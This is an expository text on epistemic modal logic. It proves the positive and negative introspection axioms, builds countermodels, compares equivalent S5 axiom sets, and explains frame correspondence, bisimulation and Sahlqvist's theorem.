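1. Assume that K_i φ is true at s.
2. Let t be any world with s R_i t, and let u be any world with t R_i u.
3. Transitivity joins the step from s to t and the step from t to u into a single arrow, s R_i u.
4. By line 1 and the truth clause, φ is true at u.
5. Since u was an arbitrary world accessible from t, K_i φ is true at t.
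6. Since t was an arbitrary world accessible from s, K_i K_i φ is true at s.

Because K_i K_i φ has two knowledge operators, it is true at s when φ is true at every world reachable from s in two steps. If K_i φ is true at s, then φ is true at every world one step away. Transitivity ensures that every world two steps away is also one step away, so K_i K_i φ is true at s too. The dual form, M_i M_i φ → M_i φ, means that if an agent considers it possible that she considers φ possible, then she considers φ possible.

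Reflexivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for 4. A common error in proving 4 is to argue that because K_i φ is true at s, and s is accessible from itself, the agent knows K_i φ. This shows only that K_i φ is true at one accessible world, and K_i K_i φ requires it to be true at all of them. *Logic 2* has an example from the logic of time which shows that reflexivity is not necessary. The worlds are moments, an arrow runs from each moment to every later one, and the operator means "it is always going to be the case that". No moment is later than itself, so the relation is not reflexive, and T fails because something can be true at all later times without being true now. But "later than" is transitive, so 4 holds. If φ is always going to be true, then at every later moment it will still be the case that φ is always going to be true.

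T implies the converse of 4, since K_i K_i φ → K_i φ is the instance of T with K_i φ in place of φ. So in models that are both reflexive and transitive, K_i φ is equivalent to K_i K_i φ, and to φ preceded by any longer string of K_i operators.

*Logic 2* calls the name "positive introspection" misleading. The proof uses only a fact about which worlds the agents' information leaves open, and does not describe agents examining their own minds.

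### A model in which positive introspection fails

To refute 4 while keeping T, we need at least three worlds, because every reflexive relation on one or two worlds is transitive. Take three worlds s, t and u. Each world has an arrow to itself, arrows run both ways between s and t and between t and u, and no arrow connects s and u. Let p be false only at u.

| World | Accessible worlds | p | K_i p | K_i K_i p |
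|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | s, t | true | true | false |
| t | s, t, u | true | false | false |
| u | t, u | false | false | false |

At s, the agent knows p because p is true at s and t. She does not know that she knows it, because t is accessible from s and K_i p is false at t. So K_i p → K_i K_i p is false at s, though it is true at t and u because K_i p is false there.

All instances of T are true in this model because every world has a loop, and all instances of B are true because every arrow has a return arrow. So 4 does not follow from K, T and B.

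Such a chain could represent someone judging a tree's height by eye. Suppose the tree is 10 meters tall at s, 11 at t and 12 at u, the observer cannot distinguish heights one meter apart, and p is "the tree is under 12 meters tall". At s, she can tell that the tree is under 12 meters tall. But for all she knows it is 11 meters tall, and if it were, she could not rule out 12. Timothy Williamson uses inexact observations of this kind to argue against 4.

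The same three worlds also show why we must check arbitrary formulas and not just one atomic sentence. If we keep the arrows but make p true only at u, every world has an accessible world where p is false, so K_i p is false everywhere and K_i p → K_i K_i p is true everywhere. Someone who checked only this instance might conclude that 4 holds. But ¬p is now false only at u, as p was before, so K_i ¬p → K_i K_i ¬p fails at s.

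To prove that T or 4 holds for every formula on a frame, it is enough to prove it for a single atom p under every valuation. If the axiom failed for some formula φ, we could choose a valuation that makes p true at exactly the worlds where φ is true, and the axiom would then fail for p. Checking p under only one valuation is not enough.

### A truth that an agent cannot know

T and 4 each help to show that a particular agent cannot know certain truths. At (A,B) in the card game, player 2 holds B and player 1 does not know it, so 2B ∧ ¬K_1 2B is true. Player 2 knows this, because it is true at both worlds player 2 considers possible. But player 1 cannot know it. If she did, she would know both parts of the conjunction, so K_1 2B and K_1 ¬K_1 2B would both be true. By T, the second formula implies ¬K_1 2B, which contradicts the first.

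*Logic 2* credits the argument to Alonzo Church and uses it against the claim that every truth can be known. If p is true but an agent does not know it, then p ∧ ¬K_i p is a truth that this agent cannot know.

The argument for knowledge uses T, which is not an axiom for belief, but 4 and D can take its place. Suppose an agent believes p ∧ ¬K_i p, where K_i now means "believes". Then she believes p, and by 4 she believes that she believes p. She also believes that she does not believe p, so her beliefs are inconsistent, contrary to D. An agent whose beliefs satisfy KD45 therefore cannot believe "p is true, but I don't believe it", even when that statement is true.

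### Two agents

Axiom 4 is about one agent's knowledge of her own knowledge. If a and b are different agents, the similar formula K_a φ → K_b K_a φ is not valid, even when both relations are equivalence relations. In the card game, for example, K_1 1A is true at (A,B), but K_2 K_1 1A is false there because player 2 cannot rule out (C,B), where player 1 holds C.

The proof of 4 fails at the third line because the route from (A,B) to (C,B) to (C,A) uses one of player 2's arrows and then one of player 1's. Transitivity joins only arrows of the same agent, so it does not imply that either player has an arrow from (A,B) to (C,A).

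In this example player 2 does not know 1A. The formula can also fail when both agents know φ, as a three-world model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. It uses the chain from the previous example, but now agent b cannot tell s from t, and agent a cannot tell t from u. Both agents have loops at every world, and p is again false only at u. Each relation is now an equivalence relation, so 4 holds for each agent separately. At s, both agents know p. But b considers t possible, and at t agent a does not know p, so b does not know that a knows p. Agent a does know at s that b knows p, since a considers only s possible there. So K_a K_b p is true at s while K_b K_a p is false, and we cannot in general swap the order of two agents' knowledge operators.

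Such cases are common in ordinary communication. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Ann emails Bob about a dinner. Once Bob has read the message, he knows about the dinner and knows that Ann knows. But Ann does not know that Bob knows, because for all she knows he has not read it yet.

Another two-agent principle, K_a K_b φ → K_a φ, is valid if b's relation is reflexive. It means that if a knows that b knows φ, then a knows φ too. The proof starts from K_b φ → φ, which is T for b. Necessitation and K for a then turn it into K_a K_b φ → K_a φ, just as they turned (φ ∧ ψ) → φ into K_i(φ ∧ ψ) → K_i φ.

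*Logic 2* gives the corresponding argument about worlds. If K_a K_b φ is true at s, then K_b φ is true at every world t with s R_a t. Since R_b is reflexive, t R_b t, so φ is true at each such t. Therefore, K_a φ is true at s.

The proof never applies T to agent a, so the principle still holds if K_a means belief and K_b means knowledge. For example, if Ann believes that Bob knows there is a dinner, she believes there is a dinner. The principle fails if K_b means belief, because T then does not hold for b. Fred's wife may know that he believes their son is drug-free without believing it herself.

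## Negative introspection (5) and the Euclidean property

Fagin and colleagues open a chapter with an Arabian proverb that divides people into four kinds: those who know and know that they know, those who know but don't know that they know, those who don't know and know that they don't, and those who don't know and don't know that they don't. Axiom 4 rules out the second kind, and axiom 5, ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ, rules out the fourth. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call 5 the most debatable of the axioms, but it has a short proof in models where the relation is Euclidean.

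### Proving negative introspection

Take any model in which R_i is Euclidean, any world s and any formula φ.

1. Assume that ¬K_i φ is true at s.
2. By the truth clause for K_i, there is a world t with s R_i t where φ is false.
3. Let u be any world with s R_i u.
4. Since s has arrows to both u and t, the Euclidean property gives u R_i t.
5. So φ is false at a world accessible from u, and ¬K_i φ is true at u.
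6. Since u was an arbitrary world accessible from s, K_i ¬K_i φ is true at s.

This proof assumes that the agent does not know φ, so φ is false at some accessible world t, whereas the assumption in the proofs of T and 4 gave information about every accessible world. The Euclidean property makes t accessible from every world she considers possible, so she does not know φ at any of them. In line 3, u can be t itself, in which case line 4 makes t accessible from itself.

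The proof uses neither reflexivity nor transitivity, so axiom 5 also holds in the models of KD45 belief, where T can fail. PlanetMath's *modal logic S5* also proves the converse, that 5 is valid only on Euclidean frames.

Two other forms of the axiom are useful in derivations. Substituting ¬φ for φ gives M_i φ → K_i M_i φ, which means that an agent who considers φ possible knows that she considers it possible. The contrapositive of 5 is M_i K_i φ → K_i φ, which means that if an agent cannot rule out that she knows φ, then she knows φ.

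### The proof from symmetry and transitivity

Fagin and colleagues prove axiom 5 for equivalence relations without mentioning the Euclidean property. Their proof differs only at line 4. By symmetry, s R_i u implies u R_i s. By transitivity, u R_i s and s R_i t imply u R_i t.

Every symmetric and transitive relation is Euclidean, so the textbook proof covers a special case of the first proof. It does not cover the model of Fred and his son, whose relation is Euclidean but not symmetric.

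Symmetry alone is not enough for 5. The earlier observer, who judges a tree's height by eye, cannot distinguish heights one meter apart, so her relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. If the tree is 11 meters tall, she does not know that it is under 12, because she cannot rule out 12. But she cannot rule out 10 either, and if it were 10 meters tall, she would know that it was under 12. She therefore does not know that she does not know it is under 12, and 5 fails along with 4.

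### A model in which negative introspection fails

Transitivity and reflexivity together are not enough for axiom 5 either. Take two worlds, s and u. World s has arrows to itself and to u, world u has an arrow only to itself, and p is true only at u.

At s, the agent does not know p, because p is false at s. At u she knows p, because p is true at u and no other world is accessible from u. So ¬K_i p is true at s but false at u. Since u is accessible from s, K_i ¬K_i p is false at s.

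Both worlds have loops, so the relation is reflexive. It is also transitive, because the only arrow between different worlds runs from s to u, and any path that uses it starts at s and ends at u. All instances of T and 4 are therefore true in the model, so 5 cannot be derived from K, T and 4. The system with those three axioms is called S4, so S5 is strictly stronger than S4. The relation is not Euclidean because s has arrows to both s and u, but u has no arrow to s. A one-world model would not work, because any relation on one world is Euclidean, with or without a loop.

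Fagin and colleagues show how symmetry can fail with a story that fits this model. Fred's wife Harriet told him that she was going to visit her friend Alice, but he has forgotten. As far as he knows, she may have said that she was visiting her brother Bob. If she had said that, he would have remembered, because she had fought with Bob the week before. Let s be the world where she said "Alice", u the world where she said "Bob", and p the sentence that she said "Bob". Suppose also that at s Fred cannot rule out s, so he does not know p there. But he also considers u possible, and at u he would know p, so at s he does not know that he does not know p.

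Fagin and colleagues add that, with some introspection, Fred might realize that u is not possible, because at u he would have remembered what Harriet said. Axiom 5 makes this reasoning available to every agent. It yields the theorem

(K_i(φ → K_i φ) ∧ ¬K_i φ) → K_i ¬φ.

In words, if an agent knows that she would know φ if it were true, and she does not know φ, then she knows that φ is false. The theorem holds because the agent also knows ¬K_i φ → ¬φ, which is equivalent to φ → K_i φ. By 5 she knows ¬K_i φ, so by axiom K she knows ¬φ. The theorem fails at s in Fred's case. He knows p → K_i p because it is true at both worlds, but he knows neither p nor ¬p.

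People often draw conclusions from silence in this way. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Alice's daughter is supposed to call her mother if she is at the playground without Betty's daughter. When no call comes, Alice can conclude that her daughter is not there alone, but only if she knows that she has received no call.

### Deriving B and 4 from T and 5

As we saw when defining these properties, every reflexive and Euclidean relation is also symmetric and transitive. There are matching derivations inside the logic, which start from T and 5 and do not mention worlds. The first proves B, the axiom for symmetry:

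1. φ → M_i φ (dual form of T)
2. M_i φ → K_i M_i φ (axiom 5 with ¬φ in place of φ)
3. φ → K_i M_i φ (propositional logic, lines 1 and 2)

*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) uses this argument to show that S5 proves everything provable from K, T and B.

The derivation of 4 is longer. It follows the one in the Open Logic Project's *Proofs in Modal Systems*:

1. K_i φ → M_i K_i φ (dual form of T with K_i φ in place of φ)
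2. M_i K_i φ → K_i M_i K_i φ (axiom 5 with ¬K_i φ in place of φ)
3. M_i K_i φ → K_i φ (contrapositive of 5)
4. K_i(M_i K_i φ → K_i φ) (necessitation, line 3)
5. K_i M_i K_i φ → K_i K_i φ (axiom K and modus ponens, line 4)
6. K_i φ → K_i K_i φ (propositional logic, lines 1, 2 and 5)

Lines 1, 2 and 5 form the chain K_i φ → M_i K_i φ → K_i M_i K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. Suppose an agent knows φ. By T, she cannot rule out that she knows it. By 5, she knows that she cannot rule this out. Also by 5, an agent who cannot rule out that she knows φ does know φ, and by necessitation she knows this implication. She therefore knows that she knows φ. The derivation uses T once and 5 twice, just as the earlier proof that a reflexive and Euclidean relation is transitive uses one loop and two applications of the Euclidean property.

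So anyone who accepts K, T, 5 and the two rules must also accept 4. Philosophers who reject 4 but keep K, T and the rules must therefore reject 5. Rejecting 5 does not require rejecting 4, since S4 includes 4 without 5.

### Some consequences

Substituting ¬φ for φ in B gives ¬φ → K_i ¬K_i φ, which means that if something is false, every agent knows that she does not know it. This is stronger than T, which implies only that she does not know it, and it is hard to reconcile with people who confidently believe something false.

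An exercise in Fagin and colleagues' book extends this to several agents. With two agents, the formula is ¬φ → K_1 K_2 ¬K_2 K_1 φ, where the order of the agents reverses after the negation. Suppose φ is false at s, and that one of agent 1's arrows followed by one of agent 2's leads from s to u. By symmetry, the same arrows lead back from u to s, agent 2's first, so K_2 K_1 φ is false at u. This holds for every such u, so the formula is valid.

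Axiom 5 covers only an agent's knowledge of her own ignorance. At (C,B) in the card game, player 1 holds C and does not know 1A. Player 2 does not know this, because player 2 cannot rule out (A,B), where player 1 holds A and knows it.

For a single agent, axioms T, 4 and 5 make nested knowledge operators unnecessary. Within a cell of an equivalence relation, K_i φ and M_i φ each have the same truth value at every world, because the same worlds are accessible from all of them. Adding K_i or M_i in front of either formula therefore does not change its truth value. Only the last operator in a string of these operators matters, so K_i M_i M_i K_i φ is equivalent to K_i φ.

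Van Ditmarsch and colleagues state that every formula about one agent is equivalent in S5 to a formula without nested operators. For example, K_i(K_i φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to K_i φ ∨ K_i ψ. If K_i φ is true throughout the cell, both formulas are true there, and if it is false throughout, both are equivalent to K_i ψ.

This simplification does not extend to two agents, because one agent's knowledge can vary within another's cell. Player 2 knows 2B at (A,B) but not at (A,C), and player 1 cannot tell these worlds apart. So K_1 K_2 2B is false at (A,B), although K_2 2B is true there.

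### Negative introspection without truth

The derivation of 4 used T, and 5 alone does not imply 4. A counterexample has three worlds, s, t and u. World s has an arrow only to t, while t and u each have arrows to themselves and to each other. The proposition p is false only at u.

| World | Accessible worlds | p | K_i p | K_i K_i p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | t | true | true | false |
| t | t, u | true | false | false |
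| u | t, u | false | false | false |

The relation is Euclidean. The only arrow from s leads to t, which has the required arrow to itself, and the worlds accessible from t and u all have arrows to one another. So 5 holds for every formula. But the relation is not transitive, because s has an arrow to t and t has an arrow to u, while s has no arrow to u. At s, the agent knows p but does not know that she knows it, because K_i p is false at t.

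Since s has no loop, K_i is better read here as belief. At s, the agent believes p. She also believes that she does not believe p, because ¬K_i p is true at t, the only world she considers possible. Axiom 5 guarantees that she notices when she lacks a belief, but it still allows her to think she lacks a belief she has.

Every world in the model has an outgoing arrow, so axiom D, K_i φ → M_i φ, also holds. K, D and 5 therefore do not imply 4, which is why KD45 lists it separately. Adding 4 would remove this agent's mistake. If she believed p, she would also believe that she believed it, and by D she could not believe that she didn't.

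Adding reflexivity also removes it, because the relation must then be transitive and have an arrow from s to u. With that arrow, the agent considers u possible at s and no longer knows p there.

### Equivalent axiom sets for S5

Textbooks define S5 in different ways. PlanetMath adds T and 5 to K, the Open Logic Project adds T, B and 4, and Fagin and colleagues add T, 4 and 5. The resulting systems have the same theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four equivalent sets of axioms, to be used with propositional logic, modus ponens and necessitation:

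| Axioms | Properties of the relation | How to derive the next set |
|---|---|---|
| K, T, 5 | Reflexive, Euclidean | B and 4 from T and 5; then drop 5 |
| K, T, B, 4 | Reflexive, symmetric, transitive | D from T; then drop T |
| K, D, B, 4 | Serial, symmetric, transitive | 5 from B and 4; then drop 4 |
| K, D, B, 5 | Serial, symmetric, Euclidean | 4 from B and 5, then T from D, B and 4; this gives the first set |

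The last column shows that the sets are equivalent. Each set proves every axiom in the next row, and the last set proves every axiom in the first row, so anything provable from one set is provable from the others.

Most of these derivations have already appeared, including those of D from T and of T from D, B and 4. To derive 4 from B and 5, replace lines 1 and 2 of the derivation above with K_i φ → K_i M_i K_i φ, which is an instance of B. The remaining case is 5 from B and 4:

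1. M_i φ → K_i M_i M_i φ (axiom B with M_i φ in place of φ)
2. M_i M_i φ → M_i φ (dual form of 4)
3. K_i M_i M_i φ → K_i M_i φ (necessitation and axiom K, line 2)
4. M_i φ → K_i M_i φ (propositional logic, lines 1 and 3)

The four combinations of properties in the table also define the same relations, the equivalence relations. Benzmüller, Claus and Sultana (2015), in *Systematic Verification of the Modal Logic Cube in Isabelle/HOL*, confirmed this with automated theorem provers. They also confirmed that a symmetric relation is transitive exactly when it is Euclidean, even if it is not serial. If a relation is symmetric and transitive but not serial, some worlds have no arrows, and the rest form cells as in an equivalence relation. To draw conclusions about provability from these facts about relations, we need the completeness theorems, which the derivations above do not depend on.

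### Which axioms are independent

An axiom is independent of others if it cannot be derived from them. To show independence, we need a model in which the other axioms hold and this one fails. The models already described are enough to show that none of the four sets contains a redundant axiom besides possibly K:

- T and D cannot be dropped from any set that contains them. In a model with a single world and no arrows, B, 4 and 5 all hold, but T and D fail.
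- B cannot be dropped either. The two-world model that refutes 5 satisfies T and 4 but not B, since ¬p is true at s and the agent rules it out at u. The model of Fred and his son satisfies D, 4 and 5 but not B.
- In each set, the one axiom chosen from 4 and 5 is needed. The model of the tree satisfies T, D and B but neither 4 nor 5.

Axiom K requires a different kind of model, because it holds in every Kripke model. We can adapt the neighbourhood model of the detective, where each world has a list of the sets of worlds that count as known there. The original model satisfies T and necessitation but not 4 or 5. To repair this, we leave the list at b alone and extend the other two:

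| World | Sets on the detective's list |
|---|---|
| b | {b, c}, {b, g}, {b, c, g} |
| c | {c}, {b, c}, {b, c, g} |
| g | {g}, {b, g}, {b, c, g} |

Five sets appear in the table, and each is on the lists of exactly the worlds it contains. So if φ is true at exactly the worlds in one of these sets, K_i φ is true at the same worlds as φ. Otherwise, K_i φ is true at no world. T and 4 follow.

For 5, consider the set of worlds where K_i φ is false. If K_i φ is true nowhere, this set contains all three worlds and is on every list. If K_i φ is true at exactly the worlds in one of the five sets, it is false at the worlds outside that set. The sets {b, c} and {g} are complements, as are {b, g} and {c}, and each of these four sets is on the list of every world in it. If the set is {b, c, g}, K_i φ is false nowhere and there is nothing to check.

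K still fails at b because the list there is unchanged from the original model. B and D also hold in this model because they follow from T and 5 by propositional logic alone. K is therefore independent of the other axioms in all four sets.

### Why textbooks keep axiom 4

Axiom 4 is redundant in the common set K, T, 4 and 5, because it follows from the other three. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues call it "superfluous" in S5 but include it in their definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that authors often keep it for "philosophical transparency", because both introspection axioms express important principles about knowledge. A footnote in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) gives much the same reason.

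Listing 4 also makes it easier to compare S5 with weaker systems. Removing 5 from K, T, 4 and 5 gives S4, which Fagin and colleagues describe as the usual choice of researchers who reject negative introspection but accept the other axioms. Replacing T with D instead gives KD45, the usual logic of belief. If we began with only K, T and 5, removing 5 would also remove positive introspection, and replacing T with D would allow the agent in the three-world model, who believes p but also believes that she does not believe p.

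## What each axiom requires of the accessibility relation

The direct proofs show that T is valid on a frame if the frame's relation is reflexive, 4 if it is transitive, and 5 if it is Euclidean. The converses also hold, though those proofs do not establish them. For example, if 4 is true at every world of a frame under every valuation, the frame's relation must be transitive. Logicians say that an axiom corresponds to a property when it is valid on exactly the frames whose relation has that property.

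### Reading the property off the axiom

Suppose that T is valid on a frame, and take any world s.

1. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible to agent i from s.
2. Then K_i p is true at s, by the truth clause for K_i.
3. Since T is valid on the frame, p is true at s.
4. By line 1, s is one of the worlds accessible from s, so s R_i s.

Since s was arbitrary, the relation is reflexive.

Axiom 4 requires the accessibility relation to be transitive, and the same valuation proves it. Suppose that 4 is valid on a frame, that s R_i t and that t R_i u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from s, so that K_i p is true at s. By 4, K_i K_i p is true at s, so K_i p is true at t and p is true at u. But p is true only at worlds accessible from s, so s R_i u.

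For 5, suppose that s R_i t and s R_i u. We need an arrow from u to t.

1. Let p be false at t and true everywhere else.
2. Since t is accessible from s, K_i p is false at s.
3. By axiom 5, K_i ¬K_i p is true at s, so K_i p is false at u.
4. So p is false at some world accessible from u. The only world where p is false is t, so u R_i t.

All three arguments depend on the choice of valuation. A formula that is valid on a frame is true under every valuation, so we can choose where p is true. For K_i p → K_i K_i p, we make p true at exactly the worlds accessible from s. Then "p is true at u" means the same as "s R_i u", and the axiom becomes a statement about arrows. If p were false at some world accessible from s, K_i p would be false at s and the axiom would be automatically true there. If p were true everywhere, K_i K_i p would be true whatever the arrows were. In both cases we would learn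 nothing about the arrows from the axiom being true at s.

*Accessibility*, a chapter of *Logic 2*, proves that T requires a reflexive accessibility relation by supposing that some world s is not accessible from itself and making p true everywhere except at s. Then K_i p is true at s but p is false there, so T fails. Any other valuation that makes p false at s and true at every world accessible from s also refutes T.

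### Arguing about axioms through relations

Correspondence lets us test an axiom by thinking about the relation, which is often easier than judging the axiom directly. Few people, for example, have a direct opinion about whether physical necessities are themselves physically necessary, as 4 requires. *Accessibility* argues that 4 fails for physical necessity because the relation is not transitive. A world is accessible from s if nothing in it breaks the laws of nature at s. Suppose the only law at s is that ravens are black. World t has no such law, but all its ravens happen to be black, so it is accessible from s. A world u with white ravens breaks no law of t, so it is accessible from t. But u breaks the law at s, so it is not accessible from s.

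Conversely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who accepts S5 as the logic of knowledge and Kripke models as the way to represent knowledge must use an equivalence relation. Rejecting only one of the axioms means giving up the corresponding property of the accessibility relation.

### Why the result is about frames

A model's relation need not be reflexive even if every instance of T is true in the model. *Accessibility* gives a counterexample with two worlds, s and t, at which the same atomic sentences are true. For every agent, each world has an arrow to the other but none to itself.

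Every formula has the same truth value at s and t. The proof is by induction, from short formulas to longer ones:

- Atomic sentences have the same truth value at both worlds by assumption.
- If φ and ψ each have the same truth value at both worlds, so do ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ.
- K_i φ is true at s exactly when φ is true at t, and true at t exactly when φ is true at s. If φ has the same truth value at both worlds, so does K_i φ.

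The last step also shows that K_i φ always has the same truth value as φ in this model, so every instance of T, K_i φ → φ, is true, and so is every instance of φ → K_i φ. Replacing φ with K_i φ in the second formula gives 4, and replacing it with ¬K_i φ gives 5, so all instances of 4 and 5 are true as well.

Yet the relation has none of the three properties. It is not reflexive, because neither world has a loop. It is not transitive, because there are arrows from s to t and from t back to s but none from s to itself. It is not Euclidean, because a Euclidean relation with an arrow from s to t must also have a loop at t.

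A different valuation on the same frame refutes T, 4 and 5. Let p be true only at t. Then K_i p is true at s, where p is false, so T fails at s. K_i p is false at t, so K_i K_i p is false at s, and 4 also fails at s. At t, the agent does not know p, but her only arrow goes to s, where she does know p. She therefore does not know at t that she does not know p, so 5 fails at t.

*Accessibility* gives a further reason to define a logic by its frames, which is that a law of knowledge should not depend on which atomic sentence we use to state it. If we counted a formula as valid when it was true in every model where p is false at all worlds, K_i ¬p would be valid but K_i ¬q would not, although the two have the same form.

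### Bisimulation

The two-world model is a case of a more general fact. If we can match the worlds of two models so that matched worlds have the same atoms and their arrows lead to matched worlds, then matched worlds satisfy the same formulas. Such a matching is called a bisimulation. In the definition given by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, it is a non-empty relation between the worlds of two models that meets three conditions whenever it matches s with s′:

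- the same atomic sentences are true at s and s′;
- for every agent i and every t with s R_i t, some world t′ accessible to i from s′ matches t;
- for every agent i and every t′ accessible to i from s′, some world t with s R_i t matches t′.

One world may match several others, so the two models can differ in size.

We again use induction to prove that matched worlds satisfy the same formulas, and only the step for K_i uses the arrows. Suppose K_i φ is true at s, and let t′ be any world accessible from s′. By the third condition, t′ matches some world t accessible from s. Since K_i φ is true at s, φ is true at t and, by the induction hypothesis, also at t′. So K_i φ is true at s′. The converse follows in the same way from the second condition.

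We can compare the two-world model with a model that has a single world w, which has an arrow to itself and where the same atoms are true. If we match both s and t with w, every arrow in either model leads to a matched world, so s, t and w satisfy the same formulas. The relation on w is an equivalence relation, so every instance of T, 4 and 5 is true at w, and therefore at s and t.

The matching also shows that some properties correspond to no axiom. A frame is irreflexive if no world has a loop. The frame with s and t is irreflexive, and the frame with w is not. But any formula valid on the two-world frame is also valid on the looped one, because we can copy any valuation at w to both s and t. So no set of formulas is valid on exactly the irreflexive frames. *Frames*, a chapter of the textbook *Modal Logic* by Patrick Blackburn, Maarten de Rijke and Yde Venema (2001), proves this by collapsing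 the natural numbers, with their usual order, into one looped world. The chapter uses similar constructions to show that no set of formulas corresponds to asymmetry or to having finitely many worlds.

*Frames* also considers finite models in which, for any two worlds, some formula is true at one and false at the other. It proves that if every instance of an axiom is true in such a model, the axiom is valid on the model's frame, so the relation has the property the axiom requires. Joining formulas that distinguish the worlds with "and" gives a formula true at only one chosen world. Joining those with "or" gives a formula true at exactly the worlds in any chosen set. So wherever we choose to make p true, some formula φ is already true at exactly the same worlds. The axiom's instance for φ is true throughout the model, so the axiom is also true for that choice of p.

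In the model of the observer who judges a tree's height by eye, let p be "the tree is under 12 meters tall". Any two of the three worlds differ on p, K_i p, or both. Since formulas distinguish all the worlds and her relation is not transitive, some instance of 4 must fail in the model.

### Finding the condition automatically

So far we have had to guess the right valuation, but there is also a method for finding it. A valuation assigns a set of worlds to each atomic sentence, so the claim that an axiom is valid on a frame is about every set of worlds. This makes the claim second-order, whereas a first-order condition, such as transitivity, quantifies only over individual worlds. The method turns the second-order claim into a first-order condition by replacing "every set" with one well-chosen set.

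Take 4 in the form K_i p → K_i K_i p, and let P be the set of worlds where p is true.

1. Translate the axiom with the truth clauses. For every world s and every set P: if P contains every world t with s R_i t, then P contains every world u for which there is some t with s R_i t and t R_i u.
2. Find the smallest P that makes the "if" part true. It is the set of worlds accessible from s.
3. Replace "P contains u" with "s R_i u" throughout. The "if" part now says that every world accessible from s is accessible from s, which is trivially true. The "then" part says that if s R_i t and t R_i u, then s R_i u.
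4. Drop the trivial part. What remains is transitivity.

Axiom 5 in the form M_i p → K_i M_i p needs one more step, because the antecedent M_i p means that p is true at some accessible world.

1. Translate the axiom. For every s and every P: if P contains some t with s R_i t, then for every u with s R_i u, P contains some v with u R_i v.
2. Move t to the front. "If there is a t such that …, then …" is equivalent to "for every t, if …, then …", as long as the "then" part does not mention t. So for every s, t and P: if s R_i t and P contains t, then for every u with s R_i u, P contains some v with u R_i v.
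3. Find the smallest P that makes the "if" part true once s R_i t. It contains only t.
4. Replace "P contains v" with "v = t". If s R_i t, then for every u with s R_i u, there is some v with u R_i v and v = t.
5. Simplify. If s R_i t and s R_i u, then u R_i t, which is the Euclidean property.

This proof makes p true only at t, whereas the earlier proof for 5 made p false only at t, because the axiom is written here with M_i p instead of ¬K_i p, which swaps p and ¬p.

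These calculations apply the axiom to one particular set, so they show that the axiom implies the first-order condition. For the converse, suppose the condition holds. The "then" part is then true for the smallest set that makes the "if" part true, and every other set that makes the "if" part true contains this one. The "then" parts, K_i K_i p and K_i M_i p, contain no negations when we treat M_i as a basic operator. Making p true at more worlds therefore can't make them false, so they are true for the larger sets too.

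*Sahlqvist Algorithm*, a handout based on notes by Ian Hodkinson, applies this method to several examples, including T, B and both the K_i and M_i forms of 4. The table gives the results for the axioms discussed so far and for the converse of 4.

| Axiom | Smallest set where p must be true | Resulting condition, for every s |
|---|---|---|
| T: K_i p → p | Worlds accessible from s | s R_i s |
| D: K_i p → M_i p | Worlds accessible from s | s R_i t for some t |
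| 4: K_i p → K_i K_i p | Worlds accessible from s | If s R_i t and t R_i u, then s R_i u |
| B: p → K_i M_i p | s alone | If s R_i t, then t R_i s |
| 5: M_i p → K_i M_i p | One world t accessible from s | If s R_i t and s R_i u, then u R_i t |
| Converse of 4: K_i K_i p → K_i p | Worlds two steps from s | If s R_i u, then s R_i v and v R_i u for some v |

The method also works with several agents. For K_1 p → K_2 K_1 p, which is not valid on the card frame, the smallest set of worlds where p must hold to make K_1 p true at s is the set accessible to agent 1 from s. The formula therefore requires that if s R_2 t and t R_1 u, then s R_1 u.

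### Sahlqvist's theorem

In 1975, Henrik Sahlqvist described a large class of formulas for which the method always succeeds. Whether a formula belongs to this class depends only on how it is written. To check, we write the formula so that, apart from its main arrow, it uses only ¬, ∧, ∨, K_i and M_i. A formula is positive if every atomic sentence in it is inside an even number of negations, and negative if every one is inside an odd number. A boxed atom is an atomic sentence preceded by zero or more K operators, such as p or K_1 K_2 p.

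A Sahlqvist implication has the form φ → ψ, where

- φ is built from boxed atoms, negative formulas and the constants "true" and "false", using only ∧, ∨ and M operators;
- ψ is positive.

Sahlqvist formulas are built from these implications by adding K operators in front, joining them with ∧, and joining them with ∨ if the two sides share no atomic sentences. Sahlqvist's correspondence theorem states that every such formula corresponds to a first-order condition, which an algorithm can compute from the formula.

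All the axioms in the table qualify. The "if" part is the boxed atom K_i p in T, D and 4, the boxed atom p in B, and M_i p in 5. Every "then" part is positive. The usual form of 5, ¬K_i p → K_i ¬K_i p, has a negative "then" part, so we have to replace p with ¬p first.

Allowing K operators in front of an implication covers cases such as K_i(K_i p → p), which is valid for KD45 belief. T corresponds to a loop at s, so this formula corresponds to a loop at every world accessible from s.

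The restrictions on φ ensure that a smallest set exists and that we can describe it in first-order terms. *Algebraic modal correspondence* (2016) treats these as two separate requirements. A boxed atom such as K_1 K_2 p meets both, since the smallest set contains exactly the worlds reachable by one of agent 1's arrows followed by one of agent 2's. The connective ∧ combines such sets, M_i introduces a new world as in the calculation for axiom 5, and ∨ splits the formula into separate implications. Negative formulas can move to the "then" part, where their negations are positive.

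According to *Frames*, logicians knew particular cases of the correspondence theorem, such as reflexivity and transitivity, long before Sahlqvist. Johan van Benthem proved the theorem independently of Sahlqvist, and the procedure is now called the Sahlqvist–van Benthem algorithm. Sahlqvist's paper, which presented results from his master's thesis, also linked correspondence to completeness by showing that proof systems with axioms covered by the theorem prove everything valid on the corresponding frames.

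### Axioms with no first-order condition

The McKinsey formula, K_i M_i p → M_i K_i p, is not a Sahlqvist formula because its "if" part has M_i inside K_i. Suppose that s has an arrow only to t, and t has arrows only to u and v. Then K_i M_i p is true at s if p is true only at u or only at v, but not if p is true nowhere, so there is no smallest set of worlds to substitute for p. Robert Goldblatt and van Benthem independently proved that the formula corresponds to no first-order condition.

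Löb's formula, K_i(K_i p → p) → K_i p, fails for a different reason. It is an important axiom in provability logic, where K_i means "it is provable that". It is valid on exactly the frames that are transitive and have no infinite path. An infinite path is an endless sequence of arrows s R_i t_1, t_1 R_i t_2 and so on. It may repeat worlds, so a single loop is enough to create one.

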